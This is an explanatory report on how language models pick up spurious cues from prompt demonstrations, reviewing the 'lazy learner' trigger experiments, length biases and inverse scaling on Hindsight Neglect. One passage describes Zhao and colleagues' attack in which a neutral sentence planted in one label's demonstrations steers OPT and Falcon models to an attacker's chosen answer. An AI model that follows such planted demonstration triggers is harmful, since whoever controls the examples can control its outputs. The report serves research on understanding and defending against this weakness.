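# Shortcuts in in-context learning: how language models use misleading patterns in their prompt examples

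## In-context learning and what counts as a shortcut

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how probable each possible next word is. In-context learning is a way of getting such a model to do a task. The user writes a prompt (the text the model receives) containing a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model's continuation of the text serves as the answer. The model's weights, the numbers that result from training, stay the same. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the case for this method by testing GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on more than two dozen datasets without further training.

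Each solved example in the prompt is a demonstration. Here is a complete prompt for sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a review is favourable, with four demonstrations and one test review:

```
Input: The noodles were fresh and full of flavour. The sentiment label is positive.
Input: Our museum guide was funny and knew every painting. The sentiment label is positive.
Input: The soup came cold and tasted of nothing. The sentiment label is negative.
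Input: The hotel lift was broken for our whole stay. The sentiment label is negative.
Input: The steak was tough and the sauce far too salty. The sentiment label is
```

The reviews are fictitious, but the frame around them comes from *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which used it with GPT-3.5.

To get a label out of the model, one asks how probable each candidate label is as the next piece of text. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, write this as a product, which in full is

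$$p(y_1 \mid P, x) \times p(y_2 \mid P, x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_T \mid P, x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

where *P* is the set of demonstrations, *x* the test text and *y* a candidate label. Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a label may consist of several: *T* is their number, and each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. If "negative" is a single token, the product has one factor. The predicted label is then the candidate with the highest probability, a rule that Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, state as

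$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} p(y \mid P, x)$$

with *Y* the list of permitted labels. Say the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.5 and "positive" 0.3, with the remaining 0.2 spread over words like "mixed" and "bad". The prediction is "negative", and the other words play no part.

This comparison puts long labels at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the label's probability by a number below one. Brown and colleagues therefore compared probabilities per token on most tasks. On a few datasets, they instead divided each answer's probability by its probability after "Answer:" alone, which corrects for answers that the model gives a high probability whatever the question.

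### Two rules that fit the same examples

In the prompt about noodles and museums, one positive review and one negative review mention food. Replacing two of the demonstrations could produce a prompt in which food appears in both positive reviews and neither negative one.

| Review | Mentions food | Writer is pleased | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noodles were fresh and full of flavour. | yes | yes | positive |
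| The apple cake here is the best in town. | yes | yes | positive |
| The car park was dark and smelled of damp. | no | no | negative |
| The hotel lift was broken for our whole stay. | no | no | negative |
| The steak was tough and the sauce far too salty. | yes | no | blank |

Two rules reproduce all four labels. The sentiment rule counts a review as positive if the writer is pleased, and the food rule counts it as positive if it mentions food. For the steak review, the sentiment rule gives "negative" and the food rule gives "positive". The two rules would also label praise for a quiet beach differently.

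A human reader chooses between the rules without hesitation, but does so using the word "sentiment" in the frame and long familiarity with what reviews are for, both of which lie outside the four examples. A language model also has that word in its prompt and has been trained on a great deal of text, but we have to find out by experiment which rule it follows. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the failure with a similar prompt, in which the positive examples praise burgers and salsa and the negative ones complain about an airport and a closed business. The model wrongly labels an unfavourable review of a Thai steak as positive.

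The mention of food is a *cue*, a feature of the text that goes with a label in the examples even though the task doesn't ask about it. The statistical link between food and "positive" is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in these demonstrations but fails elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that predicts the label from the cue, in this case the food rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Their good benchmark performance makes them easy to miss. If the test reviews come from the same skewed set as the demonstrations, the food rule labels them all correctly.

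An *anti-shortcut test set* consists of texts that contain the cue but whose true label differs from the one the cue accompanied in the prompt. Here, those would be negative food reviews. Tang and colleagues made theirs by taking every test text with a different label and adding the cue. A model that always applies the food rule gets every such text wrong. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so an accuracy far below 50% is hard to explain by a lack of ability alone. But when there are only two labels, the set contains only negative reviews, so a model that answers "positive" to everything also scores zero. A low score is therefore evidence of a shortcut only when compared with the model's accuracy on similar reviews when the cue and its pattern are absent.

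Researchers have not settled which correlations should count as spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes spurious correlations as features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general, and notes that researchers often use the term without formally defining it. It also discusses a strict proposal that every simple correlation between an input feature and a label is spurious. On that view, a correlation between "delicious" and a positive label is as spurious as one between "soup" and a positive label. The proposal has some merit, because "delicious" does not always signal praise, as in "hardly delicious", but it groups words that are relevant to the task with words that aren't.

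Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a distinction that is more useful for designing experiments. Some features, like punctuation in a review, are irrelevant to the label, and a good classifier should give the same answer with or without them. Others, like negation words, have an effect that depends on context. They are necessary for the right answer but not sufficient for it, so even an ideal reader must use them. A model should change its label when someone deletes "not" from "not good", so that change isn't evidence of a shortcut. Food makes a clean test case because, like punctuation, it is irrelevant to the label, so any influence it has on the label is unwanted.

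### Shortcuts in the weights and shortcuts in the prompt

When Brown and colleagues wrote, the most common way to fit a language model to a task was fine-tuning: further training on a labelled dataset, typically of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, which changes the weights. A shortcut that a model learns this way becomes part of the model. Everyone who runs it afterwards gets the shortcut as well, nothing in their own prompt gives it away, and getting rid of it means altering the weights again. In a prompt, the shortcut lasts for one query. Swap the cake review for the museum review and the next query starts clean. (A firm that pastes the same four demonstrations in front of every customer review will of course get the same error over and over.)

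Brown and colleagues argued that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows with the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of the training data, which makes fine-tuning a large model on a small specialised dataset risky. They listed a lower risk of learning an overly narrow distribution among the advantages of prompting with a few demonstrations.

This is a reasonable argument about weights, but a prompt is vulnerable because it contains so few examples. Suppose a yes-or-no feature occurs in half of all reviews regardless of sentiment. The chance that it occurs in both positive demonstrations and in neither negative one is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Reviews have many such features, such as their length, their tense, whether they open with "I", and whether they mention staff. Among 100 independent features, about six will match the four labels perfectly by chance. With 1,000 labelled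 examples, the chance for any one feature is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This calculation exaggerates the difference between prompting and fine-tuning, because real features are neither independent nor so evenly spread, and fine-tuned models can exploit a cue that matches the labels often but not always. It does show that a short prompt will nearly always contain some shortcut. It was unclear whether models would use one until Tang and colleagues tested this in what they describe as the first study of shortcut learning without training.

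Earlier research on shortcuts studied models trained or fine-tuned on large datasets. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked at natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a system can get this right just because the second sentence reuses words from the first. The same word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it. BERT, then a state-of-the-art model, scored about 84% on MNLI's own test. On new sentence pairs where overlap misleads, BERT and three other models mostly scored under 10%, with chance at 50%. A year later Geirhos and colleagues grouped cases like this with similar ones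 from computer vision and called them shortcut learning. One network in their review recognised cows by the grass around them. Another, a toy network for telling stars from moons, relied on each shape's position, because the stars in its training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left. They pointed out that nothing in those pictures indicated that shape was the intended criterion, and the four demonstrations about cake and car parks likewise leave the intended criterion unclear.

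### Shortcuts from training and shortcuts from demonstrations

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys the work on prompts and sorts shortcuts by where they come from. *Instinctive* shortcuts are preferences that a model has from its training, independently of the demonstrations. For example, a model may favour certain label words, or output that Bill Gates is the founder of Microsoft when the text only describes him going to a building there. *Acquired* shortcuts come from the demonstrations, and the survey lists six types.

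| Acquired type | Example |
|---|---|
| Lexicon | "Flowers" occurs in the positive demonstrations, and the model labels a negative text about flowers positive. |
| Concept | Texts about cities have negative labels and texts about countries positive ones; the model then labels a text with a new city name negative. |
| Overlap | In an inference task, the model treats words shared by the two sentences as a sign that one implies the other. |
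| Position | In question answering, the model errs less when the answer stands at the start or end of the passage. |
| Text style | Shakespearean English goes with one label, and the model gives that label to other texts in the same style. |
| Group dynamics | Label A outnumbers label B in the demonstrations, and the model answers A where B is correct. |

The food rule is a concept shortcut, because "noodles", "cake" and "steak" have no word in common. Some types on the list don't fit the idea of a cue that goes with a label very well. A model can do better on answers at the edges of a passage without learning to do so from demonstrations. The survey's other example of group dynamics, a model that leans towards an odd number when the remaining answer options are even, depends on the options and doesn't need demonstrations either. A surplus of label A isn't a cue in the text. The other four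 types fit the idea much better.

Instinctive and acquired shortcuts are hard to separate in an experiment because they can produce the same output. Suppose a model labels the steak review positive. It may have learned the food rule from the prompt. But perhaps it already associated food with positive reviews because its training text held so many glowing restaurant reviews, or perhaps it gives the word "positive" a high probability after any review. Song and colleagues warn that research on acquired shortcuts alone may therefore reach biased conclusions. They add that an instinctive preference may make it easier for a model to acquire a shortcut from the demonstrations.

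Experiments by Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, give an idea of how much of a model's in-context performance comes from its training. The paper distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the demonstrations only reveal which familiar task this is, and the model falls back on its training. In task learning, the model learns from the demonstrations how texts and labels are paired. An ordinary prompt with correct labels triggers both, so the researchers isolated recognition by giving the demonstrations random labels. With eight such demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model they tested, with 350 million parameters, still scored around 10 points above chance, averaged over 16 classification datasets.

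To isolate learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the label words with numbers, letters or symbols, which should have had no prior association with the task. Even these weren't neutral, since "0" tended to be associated with negative, so they randomly reassigned the symbols to labels for every prompt.

The steak review allows a similar precaution. An experimenter can give it to the model once after the prompt in which food appears with both labels and once after the prompt in which food is always positive. The model's training is the same both times, so a change in its answer has to come from the demonstrations. Repeating the comparison with many sets of reviews guards against the quirks of any single set. The complication that Song and colleagues raise remains, since the model may associate food with "positive" more readily than with "negative". To measure that, the experimenter would also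 have to test the reverse pattern, with food in every negative demonstration and a delighted restaurant review as the test.

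## Planted words and sentences: the "lazy learner" experiments

The food rule is hard to isolate in real reviews because people write about restaurants and hotels differently. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking ordinary texts and adding a word or sentence that had no bearing on the label. A planted cue like this is called a *trigger*, and its link with a label exists only because the experimenters created it.

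They first chose a trigger and a target label, for example "This is a shortcut." and "positive". They added the trigger to the demonstrations with that label and left the other demonstrations alone. Then they took the test texts with a different label and added the trigger to those as well. With the reviews from the previous section and one of the paper's templates, the prompt looks like this:

```
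Review: The noodles were fresh and full of flavour. This is a shortcut.
Sentiment: positive
Review: The hotel lift was broken for our whole stay.
Sentiment: negative
Review: Our museum guide was funny and knew every painting. This is a shortcut.
Sentiment: positive
Review: The soup came cold and tasted of nothing.
Sentiment: negative
Review: The steak was tough and the sauce far too salty. This is a shortcut.
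Sentiment:
```

Food appears once with each label here, so it doesn't help predict the label. The planted sentence appears in both positive demonstrations and neither negative one. A model that relies on the content of the steak review answers "negative", while one that relies on the planted sentence answers "positive".

Tang and colleagues ran this on six models: two sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and four sizes of Meta's OPT, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Three of the four datasets are for sentiment classification. SST2 and MR contain film reviews, and CR contains product reviews. The fourth, OLID, contains social media posts that the model has to classify as offensive or inoffensive. The main experiments used four demonstrations, with the trigger always at the end of the text.

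In-context accuracy varies a lot with the choice of demonstrations, so the researchers ranked their prompts by accuracy on separate validation data, kept the ten best for each dataset and averaged the results. This reduces the variation in the results and makes the test fairer, because the models did the intended task best with these prompts.

### How far accuracy fell

Each cell below shows three percentage accuracies, in order, for the original test set, the anti-shortcut set with a trigger word, and the anti-shortcut set with a trigger sentence. The paper reports the drops in accuracy, so each anti-shortcut figure here is the original accuracy minus the drop.

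| Model | SST2 | MR | CR | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 50 / 50 / 46 | 51 / 50 / 43 | 52 / 50 / 10 | – |
| GPT2-large | 63 / 12 / 15 | 63 / 22 / 11 | 60 / 51 / 10 | – |
| OPT-1.3B | 90 / 84 / 68 | 83 / 67 / 66 | 90 / 82 / 40 | 73 / 68 / 44 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86 / 85 / 59 | 80 / 67 / 63 | 89 / 86 / 31 | 75 / 72 / 55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 94 / 85 / 70 | 88 / 75 / 67 | 89 / 84 / 40 | 77 / 66 / 52 |
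| OPT-13B | 96 / 75 / 62 | 92 / 76 / 60 | 92 / 68 / 58 | 80 / 65 / 48 |

(Both GPT-2 models called every OLID post offensive, so the researchers left them out there.)

On MR, adding a single word lowered GPT2-large's accuracy from 63.46% to 22.01%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing its answers would have given 78%, well above its accuracy on normal reviews. Errors this regular must come from something that pushes the answers towards the target label.

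A drop that stops above 50% is more ambiguous. With the sentence trigger, OPT-13B fell from 96% to 62% on SST2. It would score about 62% if it followed the trigger on about a third of the reviews, or if the trigger reduced it to guessing on roughly three-quarters of them, provided it judged the rest as well as before. Most of the OPT results are ambiguous in this way. With the word trigger, no OPT model fell below about 65% on any dataset, and with the sentence trigger, only five of the sixteen OPT scores were under 50%.

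Tang and colleagues write that all the models dropped significantly and that they rely heavily on the shortcut. This is clearly true of GPT2-large, but GPT2-base was already guessing on SST2 and lost only 0.21 points there with the word trigger. For the OPT models with a word trigger, "heavily" seems too strong, since the content of the review still decided most of the answers. However, accuracy can understate a trigger's influence. The trigger may raise the probability of "positive" on every negative review, but the answer changes only when "positive" becomes more probable than "negative".

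The sentence caused a larger drop than the word in 21 of the 22 comparisons, sometimes a much larger one. On CR, OPT-2.7B dropped 4 points with the word and 59 with the sentence. The choice of word mattered much less. On SST2, common words, rare words, letter strings such as "cf" and symbols such as "&" had similar effects, except that symbols had a stronger effect on GPT2-base and rare words had a slightly stronger effect on OPT. Repeating the trigger word two, four or eight times increased the drop. So the amount of text that the demonstrations share with the test text may matter more than what that text is. Larger models also tended to have larger drops, but this trend has complications that a separate section covers.

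### What the controls rule out

The trigger could lower accuracy even if the model learned no shortcut. It might keep the demonstrations from conveying the task, or it might change the meaning of the test review. Tang and colleagues checked for each possibility by putting the trigger only in the demonstrations or only in the test review.

| | Test texts without the trigger | Test texts with the trigger |
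|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrations without the trigger** | original accuracy | within 4 points of the original |
| **Demonstrations with the trigger** | within 5 points of the original, with one exception | drops of up to 59 points |

The exception is GPT2-large, which did 6.44 points better on SST2 when the demonstrations contained the sentence, although the paper's text reports all the differences as under 5. Demonstrations that contain the trigger evidently still convey the task, and a review that contains it is still readable. Performance drops sharply only when the trigger is in both the demonstrations and the review being classified.

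The controls also help rule out the possibility that the model answers "positive" to everything. If GPT2-large had favored "positive" from the start, it would also have done badly on the triggered reviews after clean demonstrations. If the triggered demonstrations had made it favor "positive" regardless of the test text, its accuracy on the clean MR test set would have fallen toward 50%, but it rose by 2.53 points. This second argument fails for GPT2-base because its accuracy started near 50%, so favoring "positive" would not have lowered it much.

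The grid lacks a useful prompt with the trigger in demonstrations of both labels. This prompt would repeat the same sentence without linking it to either label. If OPT-13B still scored 96%, the fall to 62% would have to come from the trigger's pairing with "positive" rather than from guessing.

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, independently studied the same weakness as a security problem, in which an attacker who controls the demonstrations wants to control the answers. They also planted a neutral sentence in correctly labelled demonstrations of one label, the target. They then added the sentence to test texts with the other label and measured how often the model gave the target label. On SST2, this happened for 93% of the texts with OPT-13B and 87% with the much larger Falcon-180B. With clean demonstrations, adding the sentence to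 the test texts had almost no effect, and the rate was between 1% and 3% in the three OPT models for which they report it. They too found a sentence more effective than a word, with average rates of 94% and 52% over five sizes of OPT.

A model that guessed would reach only 50%, so these figures are unlikely to come from guessing. However, Zhao and colleagues' setup differed from that of the earlier experiment. They used around twelve demonstrations instead of four, and in their sample prompts, the triggered demonstration has a different word for the negative label from the untriggered one. Having its own label word probably makes the trigger's pattern easier to pick up, which may partly explain why OPT-13B did so much worse here than in the earlier experiment.

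### A trigger next to the label

Tang and colleagues also varied the trigger's position. It did the most harm at the end of the text, less at the beginning, and the least at a random place. They sorted prompts into good, medium and bad by their accuracy on clean data, but prompt quality made little difference, and the good prompts gave no protection. Changing the template, for instance by using "good" and "bad" as the labels instead of "positive" and "negative", did not help either.

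Position had a far larger effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. With OPT-6.7B, the planted sentence produced the target label for almost 100% of the test texts when it was at the end, 36% when it was at the beginning and 20% when its position was random.

In the steak prompt, the words "This is a shortcut. Sentiment: positive" occur twice, and the prompt then breaks off after "This is a shortcut. Sentiment:". Text that has started to repeat itself often continues to do so, so a model can answer "positive" just by completing the repeated phrase, without any rule for what makes a review positive. A trigger at the end of a text is therefore an especially easy cue, and the size of the drop is little guide to how strongly the same model would follow a topic or an attitude scattered through the text.

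### One triggered demonstration against four

Tang and colleagues used prompts with eight demonstrations, four for each label, and varied how many contained the trigger. A trigger in a single demonstration lowered accuracy more than a trigger in four, although they had expected a rarer trigger to do less harm. They took this as a sign that the models have a remarkable ability to spot shortcuts.

This result is strange if the model is learning a correlation, because anything that weighs evidence should rely on the trigger more after seeing it four times. If triggers were placed at random, a single trigger would land on a positive demonstration half the time, but four would land on exactly the four positive ones once in 70 times. The correlation coefficient between trigger and label is 1 in the prompt with four triggers and about 0.38 in the prompt with one, because three positive demonstrations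 then lack it.

The results from varying the number of demonstrations support the same conclusion. Three of the four OPT models had their largest drop with two demonstrations, and the 13-billion-parameter model had its largest with four. The drop shrank as the number of demonstrations rose to eight. Adding demonstrations gave the models more examples that paired the trigger with the target label, yet it made them less likely to follow the trigger. A possible explanation is that extra demonstrations also show more of the real task.

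Copying would explain why one example is enough. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) found in *Z-ICL* that models tend to repeat the label of whichever demonstration most resembles the test text. In the extreme case, when the test review itself appeared among the demonstrations with the wrong label, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) gave that label 74% of the time and the larger GPT-NeoX 82%. A shared trigger also makes two texts resemble each other, so if a single demonstration ends just like the steak review, the model may copy its label without estimating how the trigger and label are related across the prompt.

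Copying the label of the most similar demonstration would still count as a shortcut in this report, because the trigger still decides the label. But copying differs from learning a correlation, and the two could lead to different predictions if demonstrations with the trigger had different labels. Suppose the trigger appears in three positive demonstrations and one negative one. A model that tracks the correlation should lean towards "positive" for a review containing the trigger, while a model that copies should follow the demonstration most like that review, even if it is the negative one. Tang and colleagues never paired the trigger with the other label, so their results can't show which of these the models were doing.

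Copying doesn't explain why one trigger would do *more* harm than four. It could explain equal harm if extra matching demonstrations divide a roughly fixed amount of the model's attention, as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found in three small models. The result may also not generalize. Zhao and colleagues saw the reverse: their success rate climbed quickly as they added triggered demonstrations and stayed above 90% once there were more than four. The prompts differed too much for either finding to refute the other. It seems safe to say that one triggered demonstration can be enough to do harm, but the claim that one is worse than four is too uncertain to rely on.

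Researchers also disagree about whether models learn anything from the labels in a prompt. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) defines learning, in the strict sense, as capturing how the given texts and labels correspond. By that standard, its experiments suggested that language models learn no new task from a prompt, because much of the benefit of demonstrations survived without the correct pairing of texts and labels. The trigger experiments look like a counterexample, since nothing in a model's training would tie "This is a shortcut." to praise. Lyu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. They too found that wrong labels reduced accuracy only a little when demonstrations were chosen at random, but the loss was much larger when demonstrations were similar to the test text. A trigger makes a demonstration similar to the test text, so its label has more effect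 on the prediction.

### Writing style and text length as cues

The sentence "This is a shortcut" would be unnatural at the end of a restaurant review, so Tang and colleagues also tried writing style as a trigger. They used texts in the style of the Bible or of Shakespeare, such as "My lord, the queen would speak with you, and presently." The demonstrations with the target label are in the old style, and the others are in modern English. The test texts are in the old style but have the other label. Accuracy fell noticeably here too.

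A style trigger has no fixed wording, so the model can't just complete a repeated phrase. The researchers argue that this variation brings the problem closer to real use. A firm might well draw its complaints from formal letters and its praise from chat messages. But style is also harder to control than an added sentence, which leaves the rest of the review as it was. Rewriting a review in Biblical English changes every line and may blur the sentiment, so some of the drop with style could come from reviews that had become harder to understand. The published figures for triggered demonstrations on clean tests cover only the word and sentence triggers.

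Text length avoids this difficulty, because the experimenter can choose among existing texts without changing them. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, filled prompts with the longest examples of one label and the shortest of the other. They used seven datasets covering sentiment, inference and paraphrase detection, and tested five models, the newest of which was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The models did worse on short test texts that belonged to the "long" label and on long ones that belonged to the "short" label, as expected if they had picked up the pattern. On one inference dataset, an average difference of about three words between the labels was enough to produce this effect.

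The length bias generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and typically strengthened up to 32, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found with their planted sentence. This makes sense if planted sentences work largely through copying. One demonstration is enough to share a sentence with the test text, but the model needs several texts to compare before it can see that length goes with the label. Length biases are thus better evidence than planted sentences that models pick up a statistical pattern from a prompt. They are also much closer to the patterns that arise by accident when someone picks sixteen examples from a dataset.

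### What "lazy" claims

The paper's title calls language models "lazy learners", but its evidence supports a claim about their outputs. When a trigger and the content of a text point to different labels, these models often give the trigger's label, including models that label the same kind of text correctly without the trigger. The best example is OPT-13B, which labels 96% of clean SST2 reviews correctly.

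The word "lazy" fits these models poorly because it implies that they save effort by skipping work they could do. A language model of this type performs the same computations for each token whether or not the prompt contains a trigger, so a wrong answer saves no computation. The smallest model, GPT2-base, also had no working grasp of sentiment even without the trigger. It scored 52% on clean CR reviews and 10% with the sentence trigger.

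Later authors have sometimes taken the "lazy learner" metaphor literally. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) sums up the finding as models "giving up deep thinking". Tang and colleagues measured the models' labels and had them write out no reasoning, so the experiments have no record of deep thinking or of models giving it up.

The templates consist of little more than "Review:" and "Sentiment:", so the models did not disobey an instruction. The demonstrations fit the trigger rule as well as they fit the sentiment rule. An illustration in the paper contrasts the models with human participants who ignore the trigger, but the paper describes no experiment with people. People probably would ignore it, but because they are familiar with reviews, not because they try harder.

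### Gaps in the evidence and newer models

The paper gives the word trigger in its main experiment as "water" in its description of the setup and as "movie" in its results section. This matters because two of the datasets consist of film reviews, where "movie" would appear in negative reviews without anyone planting it. The demonstrations might then contain counterexamples to the shortcut, which would make the word a weaker trigger than the sentence for reasons other than its length. The results table also doesn't show the spread across the ten prompts, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

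A larger limitation is the choice of models. GPT-2 and OPT were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Most people use chat models, which have been trained to follow instructions, and normally tell them what the task is. Both the training and the task description could make the sentiment rule easier to recognise. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that limited access and computing power restricted their choice of models.

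There appears to be no published repeat of their design on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* by Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026). They tested instruction-trained models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-4, giving each 32 demonstrations from SST2 and an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis. They then edited a share of the demonstrations to flip the sentiment, for instance from "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say" it, and corrected the labels to match, so every demonstration was still right. Accuracy on ordinary reviews nevertheless fell, in some cases below its level with no demonstrations.

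So the wording of the examples still affects a model even with an instruction and newer training. But negation, unlike a planted sentence, is relevant to sentiment, and the test reviews contained no trigger. No one has tested whether a current chat model would call the steak review positive because of its last four words.

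## Model size and misleading demonstrations

Language models usually score better on tests as they get larger. Tang and colleagues concluded that shortcuts are an exception and that larger models are more likely than smaller ones to follow a planted trigger. This would be a case of *inverse scaling*, in which performance gets worse as models get larger. Someone who switches to a larger model for better labels might then be using one that is easier to mislead. Tang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion, but other kinds of experiments give some reason to expect a weaker version of it.

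### Recomputing the trend

Tang and colleagues quote averages only for the trigger word on the two GPT-2 models, 1.04 points for the smaller and 33.71 for the larger. They say the trend in OPT is similar. The figures below are each model's average over SST2, MR and CR, calculated from the published results, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy on clean reviews | Drop with the trigger word | Drop with the trigger sentence |
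|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 51.1 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT2-large | 62.3 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 87.8 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT-2.7B | 85.3 | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 90.0 | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT-13B | 93.3 | 20.2 | 33.2 |

The large GPT-2 contrast is weak evidence of a trend with model size because it compares only two models, one of which can't do the task. GPT2-base was guessing on clean reviews, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Its 18.3-point drop with the sentence comes mostly from CR.

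Among the OPT models, the word trigger hurt the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, about twice as much as any other. The smaller models show no trend with size, since the 1.3-billion model's performance fell more than that of the next two sizes up. The paper's opening figure shows SST2 results for only the three larger models, whose drops with the word trigger rise steadily with size, from 1 to 9 to 21 points. The omitted 1.3-billion model dropped 6 points on that dataset.

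With the sentence trigger, the averages are nearly the same across model sizes, but the results differ between datasets. OPT-13B had the largest drop of the four models on SST2, MR and OLID, and by far the smallest on CR. Across both triggers and all four datasets, it had the largest drop in six of eight comparisons. This gives the claim some support, but only from one model.

The comparison between models also depends on whether we measure the drop in accuracy or the accuracy that remains. OPT-13B started with the highest accuracy, so its accuracy had the most room to fall. Under the sentence trigger, the four OPT models still scored 58%, 51%, 59% and 60%, from smallest to largest, so the largest model did best. Under the word trigger it did worst, with 73% against 78% to 81% for the others. The drop is the better measure of how much a trigger changes a model's answers, but someone choosing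 a model for reviews that contain a misleading cue would care more about the remaining accuracy.

### Marked names in film queries

Tang and colleagues also report inverse scaling in information extraction, where the model has to copy a particular piece of the text instead of choosing a label. In one of their two datasets, the model has to find the director's name in a question about a film. They put "##" on both sides of that name in the demonstrations, but around an actor's name in the test questions. In an invented example, a demonstration asks about "the thriller that ##Nora Feld## directed", with "Nora Feld" as the answer, and the test question asks about "the comedy by Paul Arden with ##Ines Roth##". A model that has learned to copy whatever is between the signs answers "Ines Roth" instead of "Paul Arden". The other dataset contains flight requests, where the answer is the departure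 date and the misleading trigger goes around a random word.

The results table covers a letter trigger and a word trigger on each dataset. Averaged over these four combinations, the drops for the OPT models, from smallest to largest, were 9.2, 8.5, 4.4 and 5.5 points. OPT-13B dropped less than OPT-1.3B in all four, though by less than half a point in one. The paper's conclusion reports the opposite pattern. Only the GPT-2 pair fits that conclusion. GPT2-large dropped more than GPT2-base in three of the four cases, but GPT2-base found the right departure date in only 17% of the clean flight requests.

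The drops for OPT on the extraction tasks were all under 16 points, much smaller than most of those for the sentence trigger in classification. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the trigger's position varied from text to text. If so, the extraction tasks may be a weak test of the size claim, but they still don't support it.

### Lucky bets: the Hindsight Neglect task

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, provides better evidence that misleading prompts can do more harm to larger models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 99 submissions and the 11 winners. One winner, Hindsight Neglect, consists of 315 problems about whether somebody was right to take a bet. The right answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the average amount it would win or lose if repeated many times.

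Each prompt contains ten solved bets and one unsolved. These are two of the solved ones and the test from the published example, with the expected values worked out:

| Bet | Expected value | What happened | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | −$818.55 | lost $900 | N |
| 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | +$173.50 | won $250 | Y |
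| 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | −$46.70 | won $5 | blank |

The last bet has an expected value of 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −46.70, so the answer should be N. But in all ten demonstrations, the people who took good bets won and the people who took bad bets lost. A rule based only on the outcome reproduces every label in the demonstrations but gives the wrong answer, Y, for the last bet. As in the trigger experiments, every label in the prompt is correct. Human workers agreed with the intended answers every time on a sample of the problems.

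McKenzie and colleagues tested several families of models on this task. The small models all scored around 50%, the same as guessing. Models trained with more than roughly 10²² arithmetic operations scored lower, and the decline was strong in the DeepMind and Anthropic families. Anthropic's models of every size also got worse during training, so parameter count was not the only factor.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models guess because they can neither calculate expected values nor pick up the pattern in the outcomes, while somewhat larger models pick up the pattern and are then consistently wrong. This is plausible, but the decline may also have another cause. People often judge a decision by its outcome, and a model may have learned this habit from its training text before it saw any demonstrations. The standard prompt always includes the ten misleading bets, so the published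 trend doesn't show whether models learned the shortcut from the prompt or already had it.

### Why the decline reversed

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same prompts on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about five times as much computation in training as any model in the contest. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect was 46.7% with 1 billion parameters, 20.0% with 8 billion, 44.8% with 62 billion and 88.3% with 540 billion. An experimenter with only the first two models would have reported strong inverse scaling, and one with only the last three would have reported the reverse. (The smallest model had also seen far less text than the others, 40 billion tokens against 780 billion, so the first step isn't a pure comparison of size.)

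OpenAI's models showed a similar change in trend. McKenzie and colleagues note that accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents this as a reversal of inverse scaling. However, the report doesn't disclose the model's size or training method, so something other than size may have caused part of the jump. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 should count as part of the same series.

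Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation for the U shape that separates the true task, working out the expected value, from an easier distractor task, reading off the outcome. On this hypothesis, small models can do neither, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, and large models can do the true task and ignore the distractor. Wei and colleagues call the hypothesis speculative and did not test it.

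They also put a complete solved problem in front of the usual prompt, including a final bet whose outcome disagreed with its expected value. This gave the model one correctly answered case in which the outcome rule fails. With 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose only from 20.0% to 21.3%. With 62 billion, it rose from 44.8% to 62.5%, and with 540 billion it fell from 88.3% to 84.1%. If the 62-billion-parameter model couldn't calculate expected value, the counterexample would have been of little use, because the model would have had no better rule to switch to.

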